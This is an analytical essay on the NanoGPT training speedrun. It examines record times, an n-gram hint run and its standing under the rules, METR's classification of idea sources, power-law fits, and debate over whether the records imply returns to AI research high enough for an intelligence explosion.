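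The target is an average loss over all tokens, so hints that help with only some of them can save a lot of training. Suppose hints bring the loss down to 0.3 on a tenth of the tokens. The other nine tenths can then average 3.61, and the overall average will still be 3.28. At a loss of 3.61, the network gives the correct token a typical probability of 1 in 37, compared with 1 in 27 at 3.28, and it can reach that level much sooner. Each further reduction in loss takes more training than the one before, so the hints remove the slowest part of the run.

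The idea built on earlier records. Bigram Hash Embedding showed in record 62 that a table could replace some of the network's computation, four or five later records made that table more efficient or larger, and the September record made it much larger. The model has to learn the numbers in those tables, while the hints come from counting and are useful from the first step of training. Seen this way, the October jump followed a series of smaller gains, unlike Muon, which started one.

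### Whether the hinted model is the same kind of model

Brunborg presents 6.7 seconds as the world record, and it was the lowest reported time at the end of October 2026. But this is a contributor's own announcement, and the maintainers could still decide not to count the run. There are arguments under the rules for and against counting it.

Jordan's mathematical definition of the task supports Brunborg. In the README he defines the goal as a probability model of language that gives the first 10,485,760 tokens of the validation text a probability of at least exp(−3.28 × 10,485,760). He allows any sequence length at evaluation, provided the model remains a valid probability model. A model with hints meets this condition if each hint depends only on the text before the token it helps to predict and the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. The definition doesn't require those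 probabilities to come from trained weights.

The rule about data is less clear. Contestants may not change the stream of training tokens. The hint table draws on the training data, but it covers about fifty times as many tokens as the 0.73 billion that the January 2025 program processed. Earlier contestants could also have used more text, but every extra token would have taken more GPU time. Brunborg found a way to use text that the network never processes. Maintainers could treat this as a second data pipeline, or they could allow it because the text comes from the permitted source.

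One could object to the model itself by citing the task's original wording. In an early README, which Ecosyste.ms also preserves, contestants had to train "a model with 124M active parameters". By February 2025 Jordan had changed this to training a neural network, with no size given. The word "active" might have allowed a large table even under the old wording, because each prediction uses only a few of its rows. But the spirit of the task was to find out how fast a small network can learn, and much of what Brunborg's program has learned about *Moby-Dick* is stored outside the network.

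The contest had been moving in this direction for some time. Record 91, the last before the autumn jumps, cut the time by 0.4 per cent by ruling out impossible continuations during validation, which improves the measured loss without the network learning anything more. Jordan set a precedent for a compromise by listing the tokenizer run of January 2025 as notable but outside the rules.

The total speedup is 68-fold if the curve ends at 39.9 seconds and 403-fold if it ends at 6.7 seconds. The lower figure is safer for comparisons with earlier records, because contestants used the same kind of learned model throughout. The higher figure measures how much faster people can reach a given prediction error on this machine by any means. Part of the higher figure's gain comes from using CPUs that were previously idle, which counts as a software improvement under the official timing because the hardware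 has not changed.

### Where the ideas came from

In April 2026 METR published a classification of the first 77 records, by which time the speed had risen 31-fold. A METR researcher went through the code changes with the help of Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and graded each record in two ways. The first was depth, or how far from obvious the idea was:

- *Shallow* records use a library in a simple way or tune a setting, as when contributors upgraded PyTorch.
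- *Moderate* records adapt something in a way that takes expertise, such as a schedule that raises the batch size in three stages.
- *Deep* records contain a novel idea or an unexpected application from another field. The Bigram Hash Embedding is one.
- A *breakthrough* is a new research contribution that others adopt widely. METR gives Muon as its example.

Shallow and moderate records account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. Since the factors multiply, the deep records and breakthroughs, including Muon, contributed only about 1.5-fold. A record's depth is therefore a poor predictor of how much it cut training time. For example, the switch to FlexAttention, which METR counts among the relatively shallow contributions, cut the time by more than Muon did.

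METR also graded where each idea came from. Ideas that contributors took directly from a paper or a library made training 6.7 times as fast. Ideas that they adapted with significant changes contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas that originated in the speedrun a factor of 1.6. Measured in doublings of speed, the first group accounts for more than half of the progress and the last for about a seventh.

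Inventions became more common around January 2025, but the speedups suggest that they did not become the main source of progress. Muon is the only invention among the first twenty records, while a third of the next 57 were inventions. All the inventions together made training about 1.6 times as fast. Muon alone made it 1.26 times as fast, so the nineteen or so later inventions contributed a combined factor of only about 1.27, or a little over 1 per cent each. They account for about a third of the progress after January 2025, the same as their share of the records, so a typical late invention sped up training no more than a typical late import.

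The bigger change was a fall in the value of outside ideas. Excluding Muon, imported and adapted ideas made training about 12 times as fast over the first twenty records, with an average cut in training time of 13 per cent. Over the next 57 records they made it about 1.7 times as fast, with an average cut of a little more than 1 per cent. Contributors kept borrowing after January 2025, but the average cut from what they borrowed was about a tenth as large. PyTorch upgrades show the same decline on a small scale, since each takes much the same work. The upgrade in October 2024 cut the time by 8.4 per cent, the one in July 2025 by 2.4 per cent and the one in early 2026 by 1.1 per cent. Another upgrade, in between, made the program slightly slower.

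These factors depend on judgements that another reader could make differently. The most important is whether to count Muon as an invention of the speedrun, as METR does, or as an adaptation. Jordan writes in the README that he and his colleagues had worked out many of its details in an earlier contest on image recognition, and that the Newton–Schulz step comes from a paper by Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, which Bernstein had sent him in draft. If Muon counts as an adaptation, the factor for adapted ideas rises from 3.0 to about 3.8 and the factor for inventions falls to about 1.3.

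### The effect of a used-up stock of ideas

The speedrun started from a copy of a 2019 model, so contributors in 2024 could draw on five years of published research that the program did not yet use. That research included rotary embeddings and the architectural changes in record 5.

Analyses by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach, cited by METR, allow a rough estimate of how much progress was already available when the speedrun began. Both find that the arithmetic needed for this task has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year since the original GPT-2. Over five years, that compounds to a 10- to 14-fold reduction, and imports and adaptations in the first twenty records gave a gain of about 12-fold. One would expect this agreement if the first eight months were mostly catching up, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because both analyses measure progress up to the speedrun's own programs.

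A stock like this can make research look as if it is getting harder when it isn't. Suppose testing a published idea takes a day, inventing a new one takes ten, and each idea of either kind makes training 10 per cent faster. Suppose also that neither task gets harder as the program improves. If there are twenty published ideas, the contributors use them all in twenty days and make training 6.7 times as fast. After that, each 10 per cent gain takes ten days. An analyst who sees only the training times and the hours worked will find that the work needed for each gain rose tenfold while speed rose 6.7-fold. With λ set to 1, that gives a β of 1.2 and an r of about 0.8, which is below the threshold, even though we assumed a true β of zero for both kinds of work.

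The actual records show a similar bend around three minutes, where the 15-fold phase ends. A high β would also make late imports smaller than early ones, so the bend doesn't prove that the stock ran out. The quiet spell makes the bend look sharper than it would have if people like Dial had joined in February 2025 instead of that summer.

The stock of ideas that contestants can import also grows. FlexAttention did not exist when the contest began, and contributors used it soon after its release. Cautious weight decay, which keeps a model's weights from growing too large, appeared in October 2025 and was part of a record before the end of the year. Once contestants have caught up, they can import ideas only as fast as the rest of the field produces ones they can use. The late part of the curve then depends partly on how much research other people are doing, which the hours spent on the speedrun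 don't measure.

The October run also suggests that contributors had used up only the existing ideas in the areas they were searching. Counting n-grams is much older than GPT-2, and *Infini-gram* had scaled it to a trillion tokens in 2024, the year the speedrun began. For more than two years, contestants took their ideas mainly from neural network research, while n-gram research contained one that could make training six times as fast. If the hinted run counts, that adaptation produced about two and a half doublings of speed, compared with two thirds of a doubling from all the inventions in METR's classification.

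## Curves fitted to the count of records

Without a log of hours, an analyst can use the number of records set so far as a rough proxy for the work done. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) developed this method in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* using video-game speedruns, in which players compete to finish a game in the least time. On NanoGPT, the method describes the small records fairly well but predicts the two jumps of autumn 2026 very badly. It gives a value for r only if the analyst assumes something about how much work each record took.

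### The decay exponent

Erdil and Sevilla took their data from speedrun.com, which lists records by category, meaning a game together with a set of rules. Among the hundred most popular games they found 25 categories with at least fifty records each, 1,731 records in all. For each record they calculated g, the natural logarithm of the old time divided by the new one. For small gains g is almost the same as the proportional gain, so a cut of 1 per cent gives a g of about 0.01. They then fitted

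log g(n) = a + d · log n + error

Here n is the number of records so far and d is the decay exponent. If d is −1, the 100th gain is typically one-tenth the size of the 10th. Each category has its own a and d, but the model assumes that each parameter varies around an average shared by all categories, so data from categories with many records help to estimate a and d for those with few.

Over the first fifty records of each category, d averages −0.93, and the average a corresponds to a first gain of 8.3 per cent. In a typical category, the tenth gain is therefore about 1 per cent and the fiftieth about 0.2 per cent. Individual gains vary widely around this trend. The error term has a standard deviation of 1.07 in natural logarithms, so a gain one standard deviation above the trend is nearly three times the trend value.

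The trend is regular enough to improve forecasts slightly. Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first ten records in each category and used it to predict the remaining 1,481 gains. The average error was 0.59 percentage points, compared with 0.77 for always predicting no improvement. When the errors are squared, which gives large misses more weight, the advantage almost disappears, because a few very large gains dominate the total and none of the models they tried could predict them.

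### Why −1 separates two kinds of curve

Adding up the gains gives the total progress after N records. Replacing the sum with an integral, and leaving out the random error, gives

log T(N) = log T(1) − g(1) · (N^(d+1) − 1)/(d + 1)

where T is the record time. If d is below −1, N^(d+1) shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the total gain has a limit and the time levels off above zero. If d is above −1, N^(d+1) grows without limit and the time heads towards zero. At exactly −1 the gains add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which passes any number eventually but does so very slowly. The time is then proportional to N raised to the power −g(1), a straight line on a plot with logarithms on both axes.

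Fits to the video-game data fall on both sides of this boundary. The fit to the first ten records in each category has an average d of −1.30, which implies that a typical record time can never go below 64 per cent of its starting value. The fit to the first fifty has an average d of −0.93 (95 per cent confidence interval −1.01 to −0.86), which implies no such limit. But under the second fit, a thousand records would bring the time down only to 48 per cent of its starting value, and a million to 15 per cent. Whether a limit exists therefore matters very little for a contest with a hundred records.

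For machine-learning benchmarks, Erdil and Sevilla found a slower decay, with an exponent of −0.57, and concluded that the benchmarks were far from the lowest achievable error rates. But the series are short. The data run to November 2021 and cover 435 benchmarks, none with more than 13 improvements. A model in which gains shrink exponentially with each record forecast the next improvement almost as well as the power law did. Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary of the paper, *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, that the benchmark data give no definitive evidence of a power law. The exponent for video games changed from −1.30 to −0.93 when the series got longer, so the exponent for benchmarks could easily change as much.

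### Two models of where the pattern comes from

Economists have often modelled research as random search, in which each attempt is an independent draw from a fixed distribution of times and the record is the best draw so far. Whatever the distribution, the chance that the latest of n draws is the best is 1/n, because any of the n is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of records after n draws is therefore 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n, or about the natural logarithm of n plus 0.58. To add one more expected record, contestants have to multiply their total number of attempts by about e, or 2.7. If they make attempts at a steady rate, each wait between records is typically 2.7 times as long as the one before.

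Erdil and Sevilla prove this result and then reject the model by looking at the data, in which the gaps between records stay constant or grow slowly. The NanoGPT records rule it out just as clearly. Under the model, the 93 records, counting Karpathy's baseline as the first, would have needed about 10^40 attempts, yet contributors set a record about every six days in the autumn and winter of 2024 and about every five days between July 2025 and March 2026.

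Charles Jones has proposed a defense of the random search model. If each attempt combines known ideas, N ideas allow 2^N combinations, and an exponentially growing number of attempts would produce records at a steady rate. Erdil and Sevilla object that an analyst who can choose both the distribution and the rate of attempts can fit any falling series, so a good fit would explain very little. In NanoGPT, the attempts are also plainly not independent, because each contributor starts from the code of the current record and looks for something to add, keeping all the earlier improvements without having to find them again.

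The growth equation that defines r also fits the video-game data poorly. Erdil and Sevilla considered whether it could explain the decay if players put in far more effort at the start than the game's difficulty required. They fitted the equation directly to their data, got poor results and doubted this explanation. The results are hard to interpret because a list of record times and dates doesn't show how long the players practised. The equation could be wrong for video games, or the fit could have failed for lack of a good measure of effort.

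We can still work out what the equation predicts for a count of records. Suppose that λ is 1 and every record takes the same effort. The earlier formula for the cost of a 1 per cent gain then becomes

g(n) = r/(n0 + n)

where n0 is the effort from before the contest, measured in records. While n is small compared with n0, the gains hardly shrink and d is close to 0. Once n is much larger than n0, the gains shrink in proportion to 1/n and d approaches −1.

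The value of r changes the size of the gains but not their decay exponent. If n0 is small, the hundredth gain is 0.5 per cent when r is 0.5 and 2 per cent when r is 2. An exponent of −0.93 is roughly what the equation predicts for any long contest, so it is not evidence that a field is above or below the threshold of r = 1. The equation also cannot produce an exponent below −1, such as the −1.30 for the first ten video-game records, unless the effort per record changes or the time has a lower limit.

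### Fits to the NanoGPT records

A forum comment from around the start of 2026 applies this kind of analysis to NanoGPT, plotting the logarithm of the record time against the logarithm of the record number. It reports a slope of −0.80 before record 12, the switch to FlexAttention, and −0.53 after it. The commenter chose the break by testing each record and picking the one where two separate lines improved most on the fit of a single line. A straight line on this plot is the case d = −1, and its slope gives the size of the gains. With a slope of −0.53, record 50 should cut the time by about 1.1 per cent and record 100 by about 0.5 per cent.

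The sourcing is weak. The slopes come from a summary of the analysis, written by Google's language model Gemini, that gives no standard errors. The comment also credits Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of *Estimating Idea Production*, with earlier findings on the same curve but does not quote his numbers. But the slopes are easy to check. Least-squares lines through the official times have a slope of −0.80 for records 1 to 11 and −0.54 for records 12 to 60.

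Gemini's summary also describes progress after the break as remarkably consistent, which is harder to accept because the slope varied. Measured between end points, it was −0.92 from record 12 to 21, −0.51 from 21 to 60, and −1.08 from 60 to 91. The line stays straight only if the proportional gain per record keeps shrinking, and the gains stopped shrinking after January 2025. METR found that the average proportional gain per record had been steady since about record 19. In Brunborg's list, the median gain was 1.1 per cent for records 22 to 56 and 1.0 per cent for records 57 to 91. With a decay exponent of −0.93, the typical gain would have fallen by nearly three quarters between records 22 and 91.

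The time at record 60 was 105.9 seconds. An analyst who stopped there could have extended the curve by continuing the line with a slope of −0.54, or by assuming that each later record would cut the time by 1.4 per cent, the average from record 22 to record 60.

| Record | Power law, slope −0.54 | Constant 1.4% gain | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 92.6 s | 83.9 s | 86.1 s |
| 91 | 84.6 s | 69.2 s | 67.6 s |
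| 92 | 84.1 s | 68.3 s | 39.9 s |
| 93 | 83.6 s | 67.3 s | 6.7 s |

Predicting 31 records ahead, the constant-gain curve came within two seconds of the time at record 91, while the power law was off by 17 seconds. Neither gave a useful prediction for the next two records.

Steady gains per record don't show that the work stayed equally hard, and they may partly result from the contest's rules. A contributor will struggle to show that an improvement of 0.1 per cent is real, because the measurements are noisier than that, so it makes sense to wait and submit several small improvements together. If single improvements got smaller, the gain per record could therefore stay about the same while each record took more work.

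### The October 2026 record as a test

Judged by the scatter that Erdil and Sevilla measured, the October jump is 4.9 standard deviations above the typical recent gain if that gain is 1 per cent, or 4.2 if it is 2 per cent. For Brunborg's hinted run, g is the natural logarithm of 39.9/6.7, or 1.78, so log g is 0.58. Log g is −4.61 for a gain of 1 per cent and −3.91 for a gain of 2 per cent. The October gain is therefore 5.2 or 4.5 log units above the typical one, and these differences are divided by the standard deviation of 1.07.

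If the errors followed a bell curve, as the model assumes, a gain this large would occur less than once in 70,000 records. The standard deviation of 1.07 is also high for the NanoGPT records, which vary less than the video-game ones. For records 22 to 91, the standard deviation of log g is about 0.76, which would put the October gain almost seven standard deviations out.

The maintainers may decide that the hinted run doesn't count. That would leave the September record, which cut the time by 41 per cent and lies between three and four standard deviations out on the video-game figure. Under the model, the chance that at least one of seventy records would be that large is between 1 and 8 per cent. That is unusual but not absurd, especially for a record that combined several changes.

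Epoch AI used the same model to estimate that a gain more than ten times the size of recent ones should occur about once every fifty records. This was a reasonable guide for the small records. The largest gain between records 22 and 91 was 8.1 per cent, about eight times the median. But the next two gains, measured by g, were about 50 and 170 times the median.

The most likely reason is that the scatter describes how much improvements differ within an established approach, and both autumn records changed the approach. Erdil and Sevilla knew of this limitation. Some of their video-game series contain "trend breaks", where slow progress suddenly becomes fast, but they left these out of the model because there were too few to study. Only a few of the 25 categories had one, and none clearly had two.

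Counting records can therefore give a decent forecast of small improvements over the next few months, as long as contributors keep submitting records and nobody changes the approach. Erdil and Sevilla combined their model with a simple model of when records occur, and forecast video-game records eight weeks ahead with an error of 3.2 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent for assuming no change. A forecast of this kind would have missed most of the progress on NanoGPT, because the two autumn records sped up training far more than the seventy before them.

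### Why a record is not a unit of effort

The slope of the plot, without its minus sign, would equal r if every record took the same effort, λ were 1 and no earlier work counted, because the speedup would then rise as the record number to the power r. Under these assumptions, the forum fit would give an r of 0.80 for the early records and 0.53 for the later ones, both below the threshold.

The number of records depends partly on how contributors package their work. Between records 21 and 91, the slope from end to end is −0.67. If contributors had done the same work but submitted their improvements in pairs, there would have been 35 records in that stretch instead of 70, each about twice as large, and the slope would have been −1.00. On this reading, r would have risen from 0.67 to 1 with no change in how productively anyone worked.

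The work behind a single record also varies widely. METR asked two prolific contributors about six of their records, and they estimated between 5 and 40 hours for each. One of them said his first record took about 70 hours, mostly learning the program and the submission process, and his latest about ten minutes, though he didn't consider that one representative. Most of the time went into ideas that failed. One contributor tinkered for about 20 hours on one record before anything showed signs of working, but once an idea did, carrying it out was usually quick. METR also found that effort only weakly predicted the size of the gain among records with similar origins. However, most of its effort figures are a language model's guesses from the code, and errors in those guesses could hide a stronger relationship.

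Random variation of this kind would average out over enough records, but a trend in the effort per record would not. Suppose that the effort behind record n is proportional to n^k. Total effort then grows as n^(k+1), and a slope of −b on the plot corresponds to

r = b/(1 + k)

With b = 0.54, r is 0.54 if every record takes the same effort. If effort grows in proportion to the record number, so that record 60 takes five times as much work as record 12, r is 0.27. If record 60 instead takes a little less than half as much work as record 12, r is 1. The reported range of 5 to 40 hours is wide enough to include either the rise or the fall in effort.

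## The argument that the speedrun shows returns too low for an explosion

Around the end of 2025 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the speedrun to argue that very large software gains are unlikely unless AI systems do research far faster than people do. In a short forum post he plotted speed against two stand-ins for effort, lines of code and the number of stars (user bookmarks) on the GitHub repository. Contestants had made 53 optimizations by then, and training was about 23 times as fast as at the start. The newer improvements were smaller than the early ones and took more code.

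This argument is serious if lines of code or stars are a fair measure of effort. Under the standard formula with λ = 1, repeating a 23-fold gain requires multiplying all the effort so far, including S0, by 23^(1/r), which is 23 if r = 1 but about 530 if r = 0.5. The contestants took about nineteen months to achieve the first 23-fold gain. If r is as low as 0.5, AI systems could repeat it in a few months only by doing hundreds of times as much research as the contestants and everyone they borrowed from combined.

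In support, Kwa added that the contest covers nearly every part of training and that progress at the frontier AI companies also depends on rapidly growing inputs.

### Lines of code as a measure of effort

METR later tested how well the work behind a record can be estimated from its code. It compared a language model's estimates with the hours that contributors reported for six records, and the match was weak. Record 46, for example, is a fairly small patch that changes the batch size during training. Its contributor reported about 40 hours of reading and experimenting, while the model's estimate was about 7. A line count contains even less information than the model had.

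As with the count of records, a trend in the amount of code written per hour would distort the curve more than random errors would. Suppose contributors write more code per hour as the contest goes on, so that total lines of code grow as total effort to the power 1.5. In a field with r = 1.2, speed would then rise only as total lines to the power 0.8, and returns would appear to be below the threshold.

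There probably was such a trend. METR found that the early records mostly changed the model's architecture, while later ones more often changed the optimizer or the kernels, the low-level routines that run on the GPU. Kernels take a lot of code. Record 18 cut the time by 4.8 per cent by halving a single number, the cap on the model's output scores, while Record 27, which included a new kernel for multiplying matrices, cut it by 1.6 per cent. AI coding tools also make code easier to write, and METR warns that the amount of code people produce is hard to convert into research productivity.

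Measuring work by the length of the finished program instead of the lines changed creates a different problem, because some improvements delete code. Records 30 and 35 each removed part of the network's first layers, so they would count as negative work.

The gains per record had also stopped shrinking well before Kwa's post. In Brunborg's list, records 51 to 55, set around the time of the post, cut the time by an average of about 2 per cent each, more than most records from earlier in 2025.

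One commenter objected to the form of Kwa's plots. The parameter r is the slope of the curve when speed and effort are both on logarithmic scales, and Kwa confirmed that none of his plots used logarithmic scales for both. He had plotted speed, and the logarithm of speed, against the number of lines or stars. The logarithmic version can't show whether r is below 1, because it bends downwards at every value of r. The plot of speed itself is still useful, since with λ = 1 it bends downwards only if r is below 1. Its weak point is the use of lines or stars to represent effort on the horizontal axis.

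### Stars and the organiser's departure

Stars on the speedrun repository measure attention. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks software projects, recorded 2,272 stars in February 2025, and SourcePulse, a similar site, listed 4,119 by about January 2026. The 36 contributors in METR's count equal less than 1% of the later total. Many of the people who starred the repository may have been interested in Muon, which Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) presents as the optimizer now challenging Adam's long dominance. Starring the project to follow Muon does nothing to shorten the training time.

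The two counts still give a slope of roughly 0.8 on logarithmic scales, because the number of stars rose by a factor of 1.8 between them and speed rose by a factor of about 1.6. If stars are used as a measure of effort, r is a little below the threshold.

But the period between the two counts includes the lull of early 2025, which has an explanation unrelated to the difficulty of research. Keller Jordan, the contest's organiser, joined OpenAI, where the Simons Foundation says he is now a researcher. According to a commenter on Kwa's argument, Jordan stopped contributing and for a while did not review other people's submissions either, so the project looked dormant.

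Users can keep starring a repository while nobody is working on it. If the stars arrived at a steady rate, nearly 800 came during the lull. Leaving those out raises the slope from 0.8 to about 1.2, past the threshold. This problem affects the plot against lines of code much less, because a dormant project adds hardly any code.

Jordan's departure therefore explains the flat stretch on a chart of times against dates, and part of the bend in the plot against stars. It does not explain why each new record was still only a small improvement after work resumed and contributors were again setting records about as often as in late 2024.

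The same commenter also raised a better explanation for the smaller steps, which is that contestants were using up a fixed stock of published ideas. AI systems in an intelligence explosion would presumably have to produce new research as well as apply existing ideas. Lines of code are especially misleading for the borrowed ideas in the early part of Kwa's curve, because a contributor can add a technique such as rotary embeddings in a few lines.

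### Why Kwa lowered the threshold

Another reply was that an explosion does not require speed to rise more than proportionally with total effort. Progress can accelerate even as each proportional gain gets harder, as it does whenever r is above 1, and the commenter thought that even less-than-proportional returns could be enough. Kwa agreed that he had been imprecise. He wrote that the important question was whether the pace rises or falls after automation, and that even a falling pace could be very fast. He suggested that the threshold for very fast software progress might be about r = 0.75 instead of 1.

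He had in mind an explosion in which self-reinforcing gains over six months exceed those that growing labour and computing power produced in the three years from 2023 to 2025. To keep the example simple, suppose that only software efficiency counts and that it normally triples every year, so three years bring a 27-fold gain. Suppose also that λ = 1 and that when AI systems take over the research, its pace immediately jumps by some factor. The table gives the smallest jump that, under the standard equation, would bring a 27-fold gain within six months.

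| r | Time each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Initial jump in pace needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 47-fold |
| 0.75 | 1.26 times as long | 11-fold |
| 1 | the same | 6-fold |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3-fold |

If r is 0.75, progress slows from the first day, but an initial 11-fold jump in speed would still compress three years of progress into six months. The value 0.75 is not a cutoff, because the same compression is possible at r = 0.5 if the jump is more than four times as large. When the threshold for an explosion is defined by speed instead of acceleration, an argument about r also needs an estimate of the initial jump, which the speedrun's record curve doesn't provide.

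Kwa noted an exception that could affect the size of the jump. An hour of research by future AI systems might be worth an enormous number of human hours, even if those systems are not much cheaper to train. He called this the most important question to answer. The simple model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that better software increases the number of researchers but not the quality of their work.

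A commenter who had worked on a forecast called the AI Futures Model gave most weight to research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The modellers had surveyed AI researchers, whose central estimate was that progress would be 3.7 times as fast with the taste of the best human researchers as with that of the median one. The commenter thought it would be better to have many researchers separately attempt something like the NanoGPT speedrun, and use the spread in their results to estimate how much taste matters. The public contest can't be used this way because every contributor starts from the best program so far.

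### How much of training the contest covers

One could also object that a small part of AI development will run out of improvements sooner than the whole. Developers who find little left to gain in one area can move to another, so the whole may keep improving after one part has stalled.

Kwa replied that the speedrun isn't such a small part. Its 53 optimizations had changed the optimizer, the embeddings, the attention layers, other details of the architecture, the numerical precision, the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), the code and the version of PyTorch. METR's classification also shows a wide range of changes, and it shows that the focus moved over time. Architecture changes dominated the early records, changes to attention and the division of work between GPUs came next, and optimizer and kernel changes became more common later. Contributors would move between areas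 like this if they had used up the easy gains in one, so the contest already includes some of the shifting that the objection relies on.

He accepted two limits on the comparison. Some techniques help large models but not small ones, and the rules fix the training text, so contestants can't improve it. The second limit may be large, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data could account for most software progress.

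Kwa also doubted that frontier software has as much room for improvement as the program the speedrun started from. If it did, developers might have the initial 15-fold gain ahead of them, or perhaps 100-fold with the techniques that work only at large scale. But the original NanoGPT program was about 300 lines long and written to be readable, not fast. Frontier developers have already optimised their software heavily, so the late part of the record curve resembles their position more than the early part does.

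### The comparison with frontier companies

Kwa also pointed to the frontier companies. By his figures, tripling their software efficiency each year has required about three times as much labour and five times as much computing power each year. He argued that if software research had strongly increasing returns, the same gains would have needed only small increases in both.

Those figures do not put r clearly below the threshold. When effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor in efficiency divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor in research input. Kwa's numbers give an r of exactly 1 if labour is the only input, and 0.68 if computing power is the only input. These results are evidence against strongly increasing returns, but an explosion does not require returns that strong.

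The commenter who had worked on the AI Futures Model did the same calculation for OpenAI from January 2023 and got the opposite result. The commenter estimated that headcount had grown 2.3-fold a year, computing power for experiments 3.7-fold and algorithmic efficiency about 10-fold. The table combines each set of inputs with each rate of progress. The lower end of each range comes from treating computing power as the only input, and the upper end from treating labour as the only input.

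| Yearly growth in inputs | r if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | r if efficiency grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa: labour 3-fold, computing power 5-fold | 0.7 to 1.0 | 1.4 to 2.1 |
| Commenter: labour 2.3-fold, computing power 3.7-fold | 0.8 to 1.3 | 1.8 to 2.8 |

The disagreement is mostly about the rate of progress. With 10-fold progress, r is above 1 whichever inputs one uses.

The commenter based the higher rate on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Fitting the index to each model's release date and training computation shows how much less computation a given score needs each year. Estimates of this yearly reduction ranged from 8-fold to 30-fold, depending on which models the fit included. The threefold figure comes from an earlier study of pretraining alone, and the commenter pointed out that post-training (further training after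 that first stage) became important only later. Epoch AI likewise thinks that some analyses of an intelligence explosion used estimates of software progress that were too low. Forethought had already concluded in March 2025 that feedback from automated research could plausibly overcome diminishing returns.

The higher rate weakens Kwa's comparison but doesn't establish the opposite. The commenter doubted that pretraining alone had improved much faster than threefold a year, and pretraining is the part the speedrun resembles. OpenAI also learns from other companies' research, so dividing the whole field's progress by one company's inputs makes r too high.

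The ranges in the table are also based on labour and computing power growing together. During a software explosion the stock of chips stays fixed, which halves r if labour and computing power contribute equally. r is then about 1.1 with the commenter's figures and 0.85 with Kwa's inputs and 10-fold progress. The commenter similarly cautioned that the argument for an explosion would be wrong if every useful kind of research work depends on running experiments.

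### The argument after the autumn 2026 records

Kwa did not think the contest had reached a ceiling, and he noted that two more improvements had appeared in the week before one of his replies. But little in his plots suggested the speedups that followed. Record 53 took 119.3 seconds. By the end of October 2026, training was three times as fast if the 39.9-second run is the last one counted, and 18 times as fast if Brunborg's run with n-gram hints is included.

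In the nineteen months before Kwa's post, training speed doubled four and a half times. In the ten months after it, speed doubled 1.6 times without the hinted run and 4.2 times with it. The number of doublings per month therefore fell by about a third or rose by about three quarters, depending on whether the contest's rules are taken to allow the hinted run.

The hinted run weakens the point about coverage in particular. By the end of 2025, contestants had worked on nearly every existing part of the program, but Brunborg added a new one, the hint table. The list of areas already searched was therefore a poor guide to how much was left to find. The September record also weakens Kwa's reason for doubting large gains at the frontier, since the program was already heavily optimised and still became 1.7 times as fast.

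His description of ordinary improvements held up better. After record 53, contestants needed 38 more records to make training 1.8 times as fast. Someone who expects AI systems to make rapid progress through many such refinements still has to explain how the systems would produce them so much faster than people do.

The jumps do not show whether large gains require much better AI researchers. Contestants had far more capable AI systems in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, and Kwa had made an exception for AI systems whose research is worth many times more than a person's. The jumps are compatible with his argument if those systems did much of the work behind the two records, but count against it if a few people found the ideas in an ordinary amount of time.

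## Returns per hour of human work

Lines of code, stars and record counts are all substitutes for hours of human work. In July 2026 METR tried to estimate the hours directly, so that it could compare human work with what AI agents achieve on the same program. It found that as the record time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, the work needed for each further 1 per cent gain hardly changed. If so, β is close to zero and r has no upper limit, which is nearly the opposite of Kwa's reading of the same records.

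### Six interviews and a language model

Together, the two contributors METR interviewed had set 25 of the 82 records up to April 2026. The table gives their estimates for six of those records, and the last column shows the hours divided by the gain.

| Record | Change | Hours (contributor's range) | Gain | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Mixing a little of each token into the next | 25 (20–35) | 0.7% | 36 |
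| 38 | A more accurate method for one step of Muon | 16 (12–24) | 0.3% | 53 |
| 43 | Cautious weight decay | 5 (3–8) | 1.3% | 4 |
| 46 | A schedule for the batch size | 40 (30–60) | 2.0% | 20 |
| 53 | Predicting several tokens at once | 28 (20–40) | 2.4% | 12 |
| 58 | Paired Head Attention | 28 (20–40) | 3.1% | 9 |
| All six | | 142 | 9.8% | 14 |

The hours include time spent on failed ideas, because nobody could have known in advance which ideas would work. Record 58 came from roughly three days over the Christmas break spent trying a list of about thirty ideas.

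For the other records, METR gave a language model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the code changes, discussion and timing logs for each record and asked how long one experienced engineer would have needed to reach it from the previous record. In the prompt, METR warned that a five-line change can take weeks of work and told the model to allow for dead ends. METR also had the model estimate the time for each saved step in a record's history separately, then added up those estimates. The two sets of estimates agreed well, with a correlation of 0.88, though this only shows that the model's estimates are consistent with each other.

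For the six records whose contributors were interviewed, the judge estimated a total of about 90 hours, while the contributors reported 142. METR therefore multiplied all the judge's estimates by 1.58, the ratio of the two totals, which raised the average from 10 hours per 1 per cent gain to 16. The multiplier is uncertain because it is based on only six records. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62, so the average could be from about 11 to 26 hours.

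The corrected total is about 1,650 hours of work from May 2024 to April 2026, or roughly $250,000 at $150 an hour (a salary of $300,000 a year). About $50,000 of that went into the records up to number 19. Each 1 per cent cut in training time cost around $200 up to that point and around $2,500 afterwards. The cuts are compounded, so the 57 per cent fall in training time between record 19 and record 82 counts as 84 successive cuts of 1 per cent.

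METR left out the cost of computing because it was small. Each of the two contributors had used about $3,000 to $4,000 worth of GPU time across all their records, some of it free or sponsored. That is roughly $300 a record, or a tenth of the labour cost of a typical late record. One of the contributors said that ideas were the bottleneck.

### Two values of r from the same hours

After record 19, total spending rose fivefold, from $50,000 to $250,000, while speed rose only 2.3-fold, a slope of about 0.52 on logarithmic scales. An analyst could treat this slope as r and take it as support for the pessimistic view, since β would then be about 1.9 and returns would be well below the threshold.

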